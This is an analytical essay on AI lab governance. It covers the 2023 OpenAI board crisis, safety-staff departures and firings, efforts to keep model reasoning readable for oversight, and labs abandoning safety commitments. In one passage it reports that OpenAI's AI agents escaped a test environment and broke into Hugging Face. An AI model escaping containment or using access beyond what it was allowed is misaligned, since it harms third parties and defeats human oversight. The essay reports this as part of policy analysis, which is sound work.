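On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, resigned the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then sent the directors a letter threatening to join that group unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.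 More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

By 22 November the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed as a director, and two new directors joined him. Altman also accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the firm had found his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board.

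The directors gave in although no rule forced them to. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and after Sutskever changed sides the other three still had a majority. They could appoint any chief executive, but almost no employees would have stayed to work for that person.

A made-up example shows why Microsoft's offer mattered. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if everybody stays, and 10 × (1 − *f*) if a share *f* of the staff leaves. If finding a new job alone is worth 3, leaving pays only when

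10 × (1 − *f*) < 3, so *f* > 0.7

If an offer to hire everyone together is worth 8 to an employee, leaving is better than staying once the employee expects more than 20 per cent of the staff to go. When nine in ten have threatened to leave, staying is worth about 1, so even an employee who agrees with the board would do better to leave.

Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Many of them also had money at stake. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* puts the reported value of the for-profit company at $80 billion to $90 billion. The directors had told the staff very little, so a board that explained itself better might have kept more of them. But a board that ordered a three-month pause could face the same threat from staff who thought the pause was a mistake, if another company was ready to hire them.

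### The evidence at the Musk trial

More of the directors' reasons came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict is not evidence of who was right in November 2023.

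Toner testified that the directors removed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than for any single cause. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, by her account, the decision began partly with concerns that Sutskever confided to her. McCauley also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

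Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He presented the evidence in a 52-page document at the board's request, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. In it, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another, conduct he told the court was "not conducive to safe AGI". He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

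Altman denied the main charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called himself honest and trustworthy, said there had been "misunderstandings", and said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. He also criticized how the directors had handled his removal.

The court never had to decide between these accounts, but under either one, OpenAI had been much less united than it looked. Its chief scientist and its chief technology officer had privately discussed removing its chief executive, and then both signed the letter to bring him back. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He also had a financial reason to want it to survive, since WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put his stake at about $7 billion by the time of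 the trial. Anyone who judged OpenAI's unity from the signatures alone would have counted both as Altman supporters.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty makes them try voice for longer before they leave. A threat to leave can make voice more effective. In the letter of November 2023, the staff backed their demands with a threat to leave, which Microsoft had made easy to carry out.

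Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. If leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most persistent critics. In his example, the Nigerian railways faced little pressure to improve because the customers who minded the bad service most had switched to lorries.

A disagreement in a lab can end in a compromise or a departure. The best-known departure from OpenAI came before the board crisis, when a group that included Dario Amodei left after disagreements over the company's direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included seven former OpenAI leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

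Several more safety staff left in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists many of these exits, and Channel 24's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* gives some of the reasons people offered at the time.

| When | Who | What happened | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, which he disputed | Published *Situational Awareness* |
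| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Resigned | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team | Resigned, saying safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder and head of alignment | Resigned to concentrate on alignment research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety | Left | Thinking Machines |
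| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams | Not announced |

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been working on how to make AI systems safe once they were smarter than people. When Heidecke left, the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

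Not all of these people left in protest. Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. In an online discussion among people who know the labs well, one counted about six people who had sharply criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another thought only one or two people had left any lab in protest. A former employee wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies had not. The record is also skewed toward departures, because reporters hear about resignations but seldom about compromises that persuaded someone to stay.

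### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Nobody disputes the dismissals, but the two sides disagree about the reason for them.

All three had wanted to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also got permission to speak to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, and shared a version with him that left out company secrets. Korbak was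 OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let investigate a serious incident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

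OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. The company denied in a statement that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

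The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

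Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the results of OpenAI's investigation. Even Balesni is unsure, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly hoping it was just a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

The dismissals could silence other staff whichever account is true. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was "you could be next". Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. OpenAI said publicly that it agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning visible and would still bring in outside assessors. It may therefore have dismissed the researchers while accepting much of what they asked for.

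The case also shows that two benefits of a single AI leader can conflict. A lab with one strong security perimeter has to control what its staff tell outsiders, but it also has to let them speak freely if it wants outsiders to check its work. In October, Anthropic tried to reconcile the two by giving METR's staff access much like an employee's, except to certain secrets such as the designs of its models. However, a model's design may be what makes its reasoning hard to read.

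### A letter almost everyone could sign

Staff agreed much more easily in July 2026, when employees of rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needed them, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

A call for new tools that can slow automated model development had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Pachocki, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman and become its chief scientist. The chief scientist of Meta's AI lab and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety also signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across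 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by company from the first evening. The count is approximate because it takes staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (to the nearest hundred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
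| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help the government prepare. Altman had gone further, saying that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So an accident did lead a lab's leaders to pause, at least for a time.

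In Hirschman's terms, the statement was voice with almost no threat of exit. It was also a compromise, reached because the organisers asked for very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with one another. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development. Another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Both could support having a way to slow development because neither had to say when to use it. If OpenAI's leaders ever had to decide on a pause, these two would be on opposite sides.

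Some staff were cautious even about this mild request. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some probably did not want their employer or colleagues to know. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter to bring back Altman, but only about one in 30 signed this one on the first day. The two letters are not directly comparable, since the Altman letter concerned an emergency at the signatories' own company. Still, a leader planning a slowdown should not assume that staff will support it as strongly as they supported Altman.

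### Ten people on the inside

A lab might contain far fewer people who worry about the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made plans for such a lab in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He imagines a company in a hurry that talks about AI risk, but where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its own systems might work against it. He thinks this could happen even at a company clearly ahead of its rivals.

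The ten have no power to stop anything. They can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards, and research how to make later systems trustworthy, but only while the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to dismiss them. Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources and make almost no extra work for anybody else, because other teams would remove a safeguard that slowed them down. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power.

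He also wants outsiders to help them. If one irresponsible lab is ahead, he suggests that more careful rivals should perhaps work on safety research the leader could adopt, even before reducing the risks from their own products. The ten would need to talk to these outsiders. Greenblatt, who helped develop these ideas, is the researcher whose chats with OpenAI staff led to the dispute in October 2026.

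Readers of *Ten people on the inside* questioned how much such a group could do. One critic thought that ten people in a company of 1,000 researchers would get only about 0.3 per cent of the computing power, below their 1 per cent share of the staff, because the company would value their work less. The same critic argued that almost every useful safeguard changes other people's work. Another reader pointed out that a company worried about leaks might keep its most advanced project from the ten.

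Even so, a few people could make a difference by noticing problems. Suppose each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a particular danger and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. If five leave, it falls to 67 per cent, and if all ten leave, to zero. The first departures do less harm than the last, so staying matters most at labs with few safety staff. If all ten stay but fear makes each half as likely to speak up, the chance of a warning is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, which is slightly worse than losing five of them.

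### What departures do to a leader

Departures can make a lab more unified. Of the people who helped to remove Altman or had discussed removing him, only D'Angelo was still at OpenAI by the end of 2024. A chief executive whose opponents have left will find it easier to get orders carried out, including an order to slow down. But if the most worried people leave first, those who remain will agree more about going fast, and the chief executive will be less likely to order a slowdown. The July figures fit this pattern, since Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which made it easier for his employees to do so.

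The unity may not last either. A lab still needs people who understand the risks of its models, unless AI can do their work, and those people tend to worry about the risks. Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on keeping models' reasoning visible before they joined OpenAI. Dissenters founded Anthropic, and one of its own researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

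People who leave a lab also take knowledge with them, and some use it to compete. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Musk's xAI all had founders who had left OpenAI. If a leader is six months ahead and a group of its researchers leaves to build a lab that is only three months behind, the leader has lost half of its lead. Some of a leader's rivals therefore exist partly because of its own earlier disagreements. On the available evidence, these departures have hurt OpenAI's lead more than any resulting drop in arguments has helped it.

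A single AI leader with no close rival would lose fewer staff to competitors, so its board could overrule them more easily. OpenAI's directors might have won in 2023 if Microsoft had not offered everyone a job. But staff who objected to a reckless decision would also have less power. Their position would be closer to that of Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944. He had no rival laboratory to join, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him.

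## Do a lab's safety commitments outlast its leaders, owners and legal form?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised one-fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which it disbanded the following May. A single AI leader would have to keep a more demanding promise, to use part of its lead for safety, perhaps after its managers and owners had changed.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

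In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce can stop being the best plan to follow once other people have acted on the announcement. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. But people know that if they build houses anyway, the government will find it worth protecting them, so they build and the government pays for dams.

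The same can happen to a lab that promises to pause before it releases a dangerous model. In a made-up example, the promise is worth 4 to the lab as soon as people believe it, because it attracts careful staff and makes strict regulation less likely. The pause itself will cost 9 in lost business, and the lab values the extra safety at 6. Making the promise and keeping it is worth

4 + 6 − 9 = 1

This is better than making no promise. But by the time the pause is due, the lab has already received the 4. Pausing is then worth 6 − 9, or −3, and carrying on is worth 0, so the lab carries on. Anyone who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the lab will gain nothing by making it. The lab would therefore be better off if it faced a penalty of more than 3 for breaking its word.

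Even a lab with no factions would break the promise in this example. Time inconsistency is therefore a separate problem for the single-leader argument, and making the leader more unified does not solve it.

A lab can also end up losing more by keeping a promise than anyone expected. If it loses 20 by pausing instead of 9, the penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed 14. Anthropic first promised to pause in 2023, when, by Dario Amodei's account, its revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion. A pause in training would not stop most of that income at once, but the company now has far more to lose by falling behind.

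A lab may also change a promise for good reasons. It might learn that a test it promised to run does not detect the danger, or that a safeguard it promised to build does not work. From outside, this can look the same as dropping a promise that has become burdensome, and labs often give both kinds of reason at once.

### Who can undo a promise

A promise holds better if somebody other than the person who made it has to agree before it changes. The usual devices run from easy to hard to undo:

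| Device | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The managers who published it | OpenAI's pledge of computing power |
| Company policy | Senior managers, usually with the board | Google's AI principles |
| Charter of principles | The board | OpenAI's 2018 charter |
| Public benefit corporation | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | xAI until 2024 |
| Trust that appoints directors | Whoever the trust's terms name | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
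| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |
| Law | A legislature, or a court that strikes it down | California's 2025 AI safety law |

The order is approximate, since a trust that its founders can dissolve is weaker than a policy that a stubborn board refuses to change. But the principle is that a commitment lasts longer when other people had to approve it and are still there after the leader leaves. The same principle seems to be why democracies' alliances survive a change of leader.

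The legal arrangements that are hardest to undo also tend to contain the vaguest promises. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could defend either a pause or a launch on those grounds. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts will generally accept any decision that informed directors with no conflict of interest could reasonably have made.

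California's law is more specific, but it leaves the most important choices to the companies. Developers have to follow the safety plans they publish, but they can rewrite a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that amount about every eight minutes.

### When somebody else owns the lab

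DeepMind tried to make its promises binding before it gave up control. When Google bought the company in 2014, its founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and for a ban on military use. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival that December.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google, arguing that one company should not control such a powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Because Google already owned the company, DeepMind had little to bargain with when asking for an independent overseer. Its staff could threaten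 to leave, but its founders could no longer withhold their consent to the sale.

The ban on military use lasted longer, in a different form. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI principles. It included promises not to build weapons and not to build surveillance tools that broke international norms. Google removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated DeepMind's original conditions, explained the new principles in a post with another Google executive, James Manyika. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also said Google would keep human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law. Hassabis was still in charge of DeepMind's research and the company had the same owner,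 so a change of leader or owner does not explain the reversal.

Musk's AI company, xAI, has changed its legal form and its owner. He set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, though CNBC did not report this until August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI during that time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In early 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a new version within three months, but it took about six.

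xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June and raised $75 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Musk controlled the business throughout these three changes of legal form, so a promise that depended on him could have survived them. But any promise that depended on xAI's duties as a public benefit corporation had lapsed before the first merger, without any public announcement.

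### When a pledge becomes expensive

OpenAI's pledge, made in a blog post, was for 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, that fixed amount falls to 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. Several people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received even this. OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI needed the same chips to train new models and serve a fast-growing number of customers, and nobody outside the company could check how it divided them.

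OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Amodei wrote most of the charter while he worked at OpenAI. He now runs Anthropic, the rival that might most plausibly meet its conditions. OpenAI has never announced that anyone has met them. It decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can leave the promise in place without ever acting on it.

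Anthropic came closer than any other lab to promising the kind of slowdown a single AI leader would need. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. The policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

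One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Another reason it gave was that the US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

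Its third reason was that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy before it reached those levels.

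In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The policy has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, and a second list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic moved a fairly high security standard to the second list but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

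The argument from evidence is sound, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Better tests are a reason to rewrite a threshold, but not to drop the pause. Anthropic says it had handled ambiguous results by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards. It could have kept doing so. Competition explains the change better. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. If a careful lab pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it, as in Holden Karnofsky's Magma example.

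It is also unclear how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed defence by someone at the company, points out that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that people had come to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens.) One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way, and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

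Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise whenever it wanted, and the written policy said so. If staff believed the promise was more binding than the policy made it, they may have joined or stayed partly because of it. That fits the example above, in which the lab benefits from its promise before it has to give anything up to keep it.

One detail of the new policy supports the case for a single leader. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic seems to accept that a lab far enough ahead could reasonably pause. But the company itself would judge whether its lead was significant, and a lab that wants to continue can nearly always point to a rival that might be close.

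### When a lab changes its legal form

OpenAI wanted to change its legal form because it needed money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. It said investors putting in large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A few months later the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

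State attorneys general enforce the rule that charities must use their assets for their stated purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and works mainly in California, so it could not complete the change if either state's attorney general opposed it. In May 2025, after talks with both, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and the right to appoint its directors. Investors' profits no longer had a limit, which ended the cap OpenAI had promised in 2019. The attorneys general set several conditions:

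- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it governs itself.

These conditions are much more specific than a duty to balance interests, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them by editing a web page. They let the safety committee stop a release but do not require it to. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation and the company had almost the same directors, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The conditions could also change. An expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the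 attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Even so, the nonprofit kept control that OpenAI's managers had proposed to take away. The main difference from the 20 per cent pledge is that two officials outside the company could object to the proposal.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose most of its directors. Time reports that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer was good news for investors, but perhaps less so for anyone who hoped that a board would overrule a chief executive in an emergency.

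Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. That sale and a private one to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others raised more than $107 billion. Anthropic is the first frontier AI company to trade on a stock exchange, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). It has given its shareholders almost no power to press it to put profit first, as public shareholders often do.

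Anthropic's filing divides control among several groups. The trust has a special share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold another, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. New share issues cannot dilute the founders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Their share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the group, while the trust's share has no end date. The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

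If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has a majority, but if one founder leaves, the other six could split evenly over a slowdown that needs a shareholder vote. The decision would then pass to people who bought the stock to make money. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, so this may never matter, but the protection against investors depends on their continuing to agree.

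The trust also has less power than its four board seats suggest. The filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To force a pause against his wishes, they would have to choose directors who favoured one. Those directors would have to outvote the rest of the board, and the staff would then have to carry out the order, which is the step where OpenAI's board failed.

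Even the trust's majority on the board has depended on keeping its seats filled. In early October, one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Amodei could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company's rules before the listing. The seat had been empty since May, so for about five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted him.

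Outsiders could not easily tell who could abolish the trust, because its founding agreement was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described its terms as undisclosed four days before the filing. In June, Fortune reported a paper's claim that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The blogger thezvi concluded from the later filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trust is therefore a better defence against outside investors than against the people who run the company.

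Employees could strengthen or weaken the lab's safety commitments. Their voting power comes from a special class of shares and depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes are probably more committed to the mission than the average employee. But most staff cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and a pause announced during that time would probably lower the share price before they could sell. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees can back a chief executive when their jobs and shares are at risk.

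The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Three months of those payments come to about $17 billion, which it could cover from its reserves even if revenue stopped. But the total is nearly seven times its reserves, so the company depends on years of further growth. It can afford the three-month pause in the usual example much more easily than a pause of several years.

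The filing warns investors that the company's mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning gives directors some protection against shareholder complaints if they slow down. But on thezvi's reading, Anthropic also says that it will not slow the frontier by itself and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. In September Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, but the only step Anthropic had committed to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The filing is consistent with that position, but it leaves little hope that Anthropic would slow down alone.

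Going public may make it more expensive for a lab to break some of its safety promises, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices. Private companies face less risk of such lawsuits. A listed lab will probably break fewer promises but also make weaker ones, since its lawyers will remove anything it might fail to do.

### The promises compared

| Promise | Trigger for change | Outcome |
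|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: an independent ethics board (2014) | Google's ownership | The board reportedly met once; talks on independence ended in 2021 |
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Competition between countries | Removed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI: help a careful rival that is close to AGI (2018) | None so far | Never used |
| OpenAI: a limit on investors' profits (2019) | Need for capital | Ended in October 2025 |
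| OpenAI: control by the nonprofit (2019) | Need for capital | Kept, with conditions from two attorneys general |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of its 2023 computing power for safety (2023) | Other demands for chips | Reportedly never delivered; team disbanded in May 2024 |
| xAI: public benefit status (2023) | No public reason | Dropped by May 2024 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Rivals, unclear tests and little regulation | Dropped in February 2026 |
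| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for riskier models (2023) | Models close to the threshold | Kept; in force since May 2025 |
| Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors (2023) | Stock market listing | Kept, though founders and employees together can overrule it |

The table broadly supports the ranking. The promises that managers or an owner could drop on their own were mostly dropped, while the two about who appoints the directors survived a change of legal form. But labs choose which device to use for each promise. They may use a binding one only for promises they expect to be easy to keep, which might have lasted without it.

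Kept promises also attract less notice. Suppose labs make 100 promises and keep 80, and reporters cover 90 per cent of the broken ones and 10 per cent of the kept ones. Readers will see 18 stories about broken promises and 8 about kept ones, and will think labs break about 69 per cent of their promises rather than 20 per cent. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has a full list of the promises labs have made. Such a list would include Anthropic's promise to introduce stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons when its models became capable enough. The company introduced them in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had reached that point.

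Anthropic describes the burden of those safeguards as reasonable. A slowdown would be a far greater burden, and none of these labs had a clear and lasting lead when it changed its promise. Google and Anthropic both cited competition as a reason, and OpenAI was short of chips and capital partly because it was competing too. A leader with no close rival could not cite competition, which is a point in favour of having such a leader. But it would still have investors to repay, and there is no sign that Google needed pressure from a rival to refuse DeepMind its independence.

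## Would replacing staff with AI make the leader more unified?

OpenAI's directors reversed their firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 because almost the whole staff threatened to leave. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the directors could have let the staff leave and kept the company running. The leaders of labs and states still need thousands of people, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, tell a journalist or resign. AI workers might not do any of these things.

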